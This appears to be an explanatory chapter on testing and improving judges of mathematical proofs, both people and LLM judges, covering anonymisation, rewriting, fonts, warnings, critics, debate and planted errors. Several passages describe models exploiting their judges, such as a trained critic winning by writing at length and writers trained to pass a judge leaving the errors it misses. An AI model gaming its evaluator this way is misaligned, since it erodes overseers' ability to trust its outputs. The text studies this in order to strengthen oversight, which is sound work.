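An author's name is the easiest cue to remove. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber, Sabiou Inoua and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. Among reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the associate's name.

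The paper was the same each time, so the names caused the differences. But nobody knows which verdict the paper deserved, so the experiment can't show that the reviewers who saw no name judged it better. To measure d′, an experimenter would need a set of papers with known faults.

Hiding a name makes the most sense when somebody else can take it into account later. In the earlier example, a referee accepts every proof from a trusted author. Hiding the name would lower the referee's own accuracy from 90% to 79%, but the editor would get a verdict based on checking the proof and could combine it with the author's record.

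Hiding a label from a model judge usually means deleting a line from the prompt. That would have prevented the shifts of up to 74 points that date and education labels produced. But deleting labels works only for cues somebody has thought of, and a distinctive style can still reveal the author.

### Rewriting work in a uniform style

Presentation is harder to hide because it is part of the text. A model could rewrite every proof in the same plain format before the judge reads it, which would remove differences in spelling, layout and confident phrasing.

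The rewriting can change the mathematics. The argument with headings has the cases n = 6j + 1 and n = 6j + 4, which leave out half the numbers it needs. A model might replace them with 3k + 1 and 3k + 2, the cases in the standard proof, and the judge would then accept a proof the author never gave. Rewriting could also damage the untidy argument. Its aside "k can be 0" looks unnecessary, but a model that drops it and makes k a positive integer leaves out n = 1 and n = 2.

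Rewriting that only occasionally changes a proof's validity still makes it harder to tell from the marker's verdicts which original proofs were valid. Suppose a marker accepts 80% of valid proofs and 30% of invalid ones, and that rewriting repairs one invalid proof in ten and breaks one valid proof in fifty. After rewriting, the marker accepts 79% of the proofs that were originally valid and 35% of those that were originally invalid. This lowers d′ from 1.37 to 1.19, so hiding the cues would have to raise d′ by at least as much to be worthwhile.

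A judge who has to point to each fault in the original proof will discover errors that rewriting introduced. To catch errors that rewriting repaired, a judge can grade both versions, and an expert can check any proof whose verdict changes.

Another option is to correct the scores instead of changing the text. Yann Dubois, Balázs Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They estimated how a model judge would have chosen between chatbots if their answers had been equally long. The corrected ranking agreed more closely with people's preferences (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94). The correction makes a model's average score more accurate, but it doesn't help a reader check whether a particular proof holds.

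### The story of the hard-to-read font

If judges don't check because nothing prompts them to, making the text slightly harder to read might help. In a study published in 2007, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. Students who read the problems in normal print solved an average of 1.90 of the three, while those who read them in a faint, awkward font solved 2.45 (p = .03). The researchers proposed that people mistake difficulty in reading for difficulty in the problem, and so think harder.

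In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Among more than 7,300 participants, the average number of right answers was 1.43 with normal print and 1.42 with the difficult font. The 95% interval for the font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer right answers to 0.05 more.

The original difference came entirely from one problem, which asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Sixteen of the 20 students with the difficult font solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 with normal print. The font didn't help with the bat-and-ball problem. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widget problem, so the original study's normal-print group probably did badly by chance.

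People did take slightly longer with the difficult font, about 53 seconds compared with 50. Meyer and colleagues point out that people may have spent the extra time reading, or wondering about the font. Slower work is therefore weak evidence of better checking.

The 2007 paper also reported that difficult fonts improved people's performance on syllogisms by 0.64 standard deviations. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated that experiment with a much larger sample in *Many Labs 2*. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives their result as −0.03. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit at any level of numeracy. *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) is a partial exception. It studied how far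 a problem's wording sways people's choices, and found no reliable effect of the font at first, but in a larger sample the difficult font reduced the influence of wording.

People still promote the idea, although the evidence for it has not held up. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, describes a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommended hard-to-read fonts to help people find errors in AI transcripts. Such fonts could well do harm when people judge proofs, since markers gave lower scores to essays in poor handwriting.

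### Incentives, accountability and arguing the other side

Prompting doubt helps only people who can find the right answer once they look for it. Meyer and colleagues told 5,325 participants that the tempting answers to all three problems were wrong and let them try again. Only 2,145 of them (40%) then had all three right. A marker who knows that a proof contains an error may likewise fail to find it.

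Financial incentives have much the same limitation. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2023) offered some of 1,236 students in Nairobi very large rewards for avoiding well-known errors of judgment. The rewards increased response times by 40% but improved accuracy only slightly or not at all.

Making people justify their verdicts can help, depending on who will hear the justification. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and method and whose views they don't know. If a marker already knows that the head of department likes the proof, having to explain the mark may only lead the marker to defend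 it better.

A more specific instruction is to consider the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested it in *Considering the opposite* (1984), both on how people assess evidence about social issues and on how they test impressions of someone's personality. Students assessing evidence had to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. This reduced bias more than telling students to be as fair as possible. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts were less influenced by a suggested value after listing arguments against it.

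A marker checking a proof could ask, "Would I accept this step if it led to a false theorem?" For the tidy argument about multiples of 3, this question leads fairly directly to the version about 4. But neither paper measured how well people separate valid from invalid arguments. Markers who always look for reasons to reject will probably become stricter, so it seems safer to ask them for reasons against whichever verdict they have reached.

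### Warning model judges about an incomplete record

A general warning in the prompt did little to help the judges that read persuasive explanations. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) reports more success with a warning about a specific defect. Its judges checked whether an answer cited a technical standard that was still in force on a given date. They received the titles, dates and summaries of the cited standard and a newer one, and in some conditions also a line from a record of which standards had been replaced.

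The researchers took 48 real replacements and deleted half of them from the record, which then listed those 24 outdated standards as "in force". They also wrote 48 correct answers citing standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. The record correctly listed these as in force. In each cell, the first number is how many of the 24 outdated citations the judge caught, and the second is how many of the 48 correct answers it wrongly flagged:

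| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 1 |

All four judges caught fewer outdated citations with the record than without it, although they had the same documents. They didn't comment on most of the citations they missed. When warned that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements, three judges caught about as many outdated citations, and raised about as many false alarms, as they had without the record. Gemma recovered only a few of the catches it had lost.

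The warning clearly made judges readier to object, but it is hard to say whether it improved discriminability. Claude is the only judge with no zeros in its row, which makes its d′ easy to calculate. That d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.6, though with so few items this could be chance.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, since a judge weighing the two would have had no reason to raise more false alarms. That seems too harsh, because the record gave the same "in force" line for the outdated standards and the merely updated ones. Once a judge knew the line was unreliable, only the documents could distinguish them. The judges also kept using the record where it was informative. With the warning, each caught all 24 outdated citations that the record still listed, which none had managed without a record.

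In a pilot study of other remedies, hiding the documents' identifying numbers didn't generally help, but telling judges to check first whether a document had been replaced improved the results of all four judges given that instruction. The number of outdated citations a judge catches is a poor measure on its own. The older model Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of 48 citations of the same documents on dates when they were still in force. It seems to have judged whether the document was old instead of whether it was in force on that date. Giving it two worked examples cut those false alarms from 43 to 5 and made it much better overall at distinguishing outdated citations from valid ones.

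### Training people to explain each line

Worked examples can also change how people read. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis taught mathematics students at Loughborough to explain each line of a proof to themselves, using earlier lines or what they already knew. The training took about 20 minutes and included one demonstration and one practice proof.

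In the first experiment, 76 students either took the training or read a passage on the history of right-angled triangles, and then read a proof. The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on a comprehension test, compared with 14.2 for the others. They also supplied about twice as many of the reasons that the proof left unstated (6.0 versus 3.2). In the second experiment, eye-tracking showed that trained students moved their gaze between lines more often, as the mathematicians in the earlier eye-tracking study had.

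The effect was smaller in ordinary lectures. Among 107 first-year students, a 15-minute booklet raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations on the day and 0.35 twenty days later. Ryan and Koppenhofer (2022) tested self-explanation with 199 students learning statistics and found that it helped them learn the material but not retain it.

These tests measured whether students understood a proof, not whether they could tell valid proofs from invalid ones. Supplying missing reasons is part of both tasks, so the training could well raise d′. But a student trained to explain every line may invent a reason for a line that has none. Line 2 of the tidy argument would be a good test because the only honest self-explanation is that the line doesn't follow.

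Better reading habits also can't replace knowledge of the subject. A reader who doesn't know what a prime is can't check a proof about primes, however carefully they compare its lines. *Undergraduate students' mathematical proof skills*, a study of 64 first-year students, found that conceptual knowledge was crucial to validating proofs.

### Critics and debates

Someone other than the judge can also raise doubts. A *critic* is a person or model that looks for faults in a piece of work and reports them to the judge. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite verdicts.

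In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese, Rai Michael Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained an LLM critic to review code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

Debate looks most useful when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had people judge answers about a story they couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate in which the models quoted the story, and 60% without any help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues found that debate helped model judges in this situation, but that results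 were mixed when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

A proof is usually in that second category, since the judge has the whole text. A critic can still help by pointing to the right line. But a critic's report is also a persuasive text, and a judge who can't check the proof may not be able to check the criticism either. With the critic that Google DeepMind trained in 2026, a model took longer to start exploiting its judge, but the critic also learned to win by writing at length.

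One way to limit this is to accept only objections that the judge can test. "Line 2 lacks rigour" could apply to almost any proof, whereas the judge can check the objection "Line 2 uses a step that fails for n = 2 if you replace 3 with 4". An experimenter should also send the critic valid proofs. If the judge then rejects as many additional valid proofs as additional invalid ones, the critic has only made the judge stricter.

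### Planting known errors

All these remedies need testing on the judges who will use them. The people running an oversight task usually don't know which of the real proofs are invalid, so they can't count the judge's mistakes. But they can mix in proofs whose validity they know, without telling the judge which ones these are.

One way to test judges is to plant known problems in the material they check. Airport security software does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Sara Schroter, Nick Black and colleagues tested peer reviewers this way in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They planted nine major errors in each paper and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, and training improved later results only a little.

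Suppose a team plants 40 invalid proofs and the judge accepts 12. The estimated false acceptance rate is 12/40, or 30%. With so few proofs, this is a rough estimate. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.30, n is 40 and z is 1.96, so the interval runs from 18% to 45%. Narrowing it to about 5 points either side would take roughly 320 planted errors.

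The choice of errors matters as well as the number. In their pilot, Shah and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 still caught 10 of the 11 errors it otherwise caught when they gave it the incomplete record. In the main experiment, which used a different set of missing links, it still caught 9 of 17.

A judge should get credit for catching a planted fault only if it names that fault. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given citations without the documents, it objected to all 24 outdated ones but gave the right reason for only 11, so counting every objection would have given it a perfect score.

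Planting valid proofs too gives the team H, the share of valid proofs that the judge accepts, and so d′ and c. It also lets them estimate how much of the real work is invalid. If A is the share of real proofs that the judge accepts and F is the false acceptance rate, then:

share invalid = (H − A) / (H − F)

Suppose H is 97%, A is 90% and F is 30%. In a batch of 1,000 real proofs, about 104 are then invalid, and the judge has accepted about 31 of those. These estimates are sensitive to H. If H were 95%, about 77 proofs would be invalid, and the judge would have accepted about 23 of them.

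### Correcting for rarity

People miss more faults when faults are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments suggest that rarity mainly changes people's decision criterion, making them readier to say nothing is there.

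A test in which half the proofs are invalid could therefore make a judge look too good. The shift that Wolfe and colleagues found, from 7% to 30%, offers a rough correction. It is a change of 0.95 on the z scale. If the judge's 30% came from a test with half the proofs invalid, the same shift would raise it to about 67% when only one proof in a hundred is invalid. Checking a proof is very different from searching a screen, so a team would do better to plant errors at two or three rates and measure the change directly.

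Planting errors as a permanent practice also makes errors more common, which might keep markers alert to the real ones. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. A model judge that reads each proof in a separate session can't learn how rare errors are from earlier proofs, but its prompt or training might still lead it to expect valid work.

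### Why planted errors may be too easy

People plant errors they can think of, and an altered line often clashes with the lines around it. A natural error is one its author missed, and the rest of the proof usually fits it. If developers have trained the writer to score well with the judge, or kept only the attempts that did, the remaining errors are the ones this judge tends to miss. Thirty percent would then be closer to a lower limit than to a fair estimate.

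Teams can make the test more realistic by planting mistakes that experts found in earlier work by the same model. They can also prepare a polished and a plain version of each faulty proof and give each judge only one of the two.

To find out how planted errors compare with natural ones, experts have to read a random sample of the real proofs the judge accepted. This is slow because, with 31 invalid proofs among 900 accepted, an expert would read about 29 proofs on average to find each invalid one.
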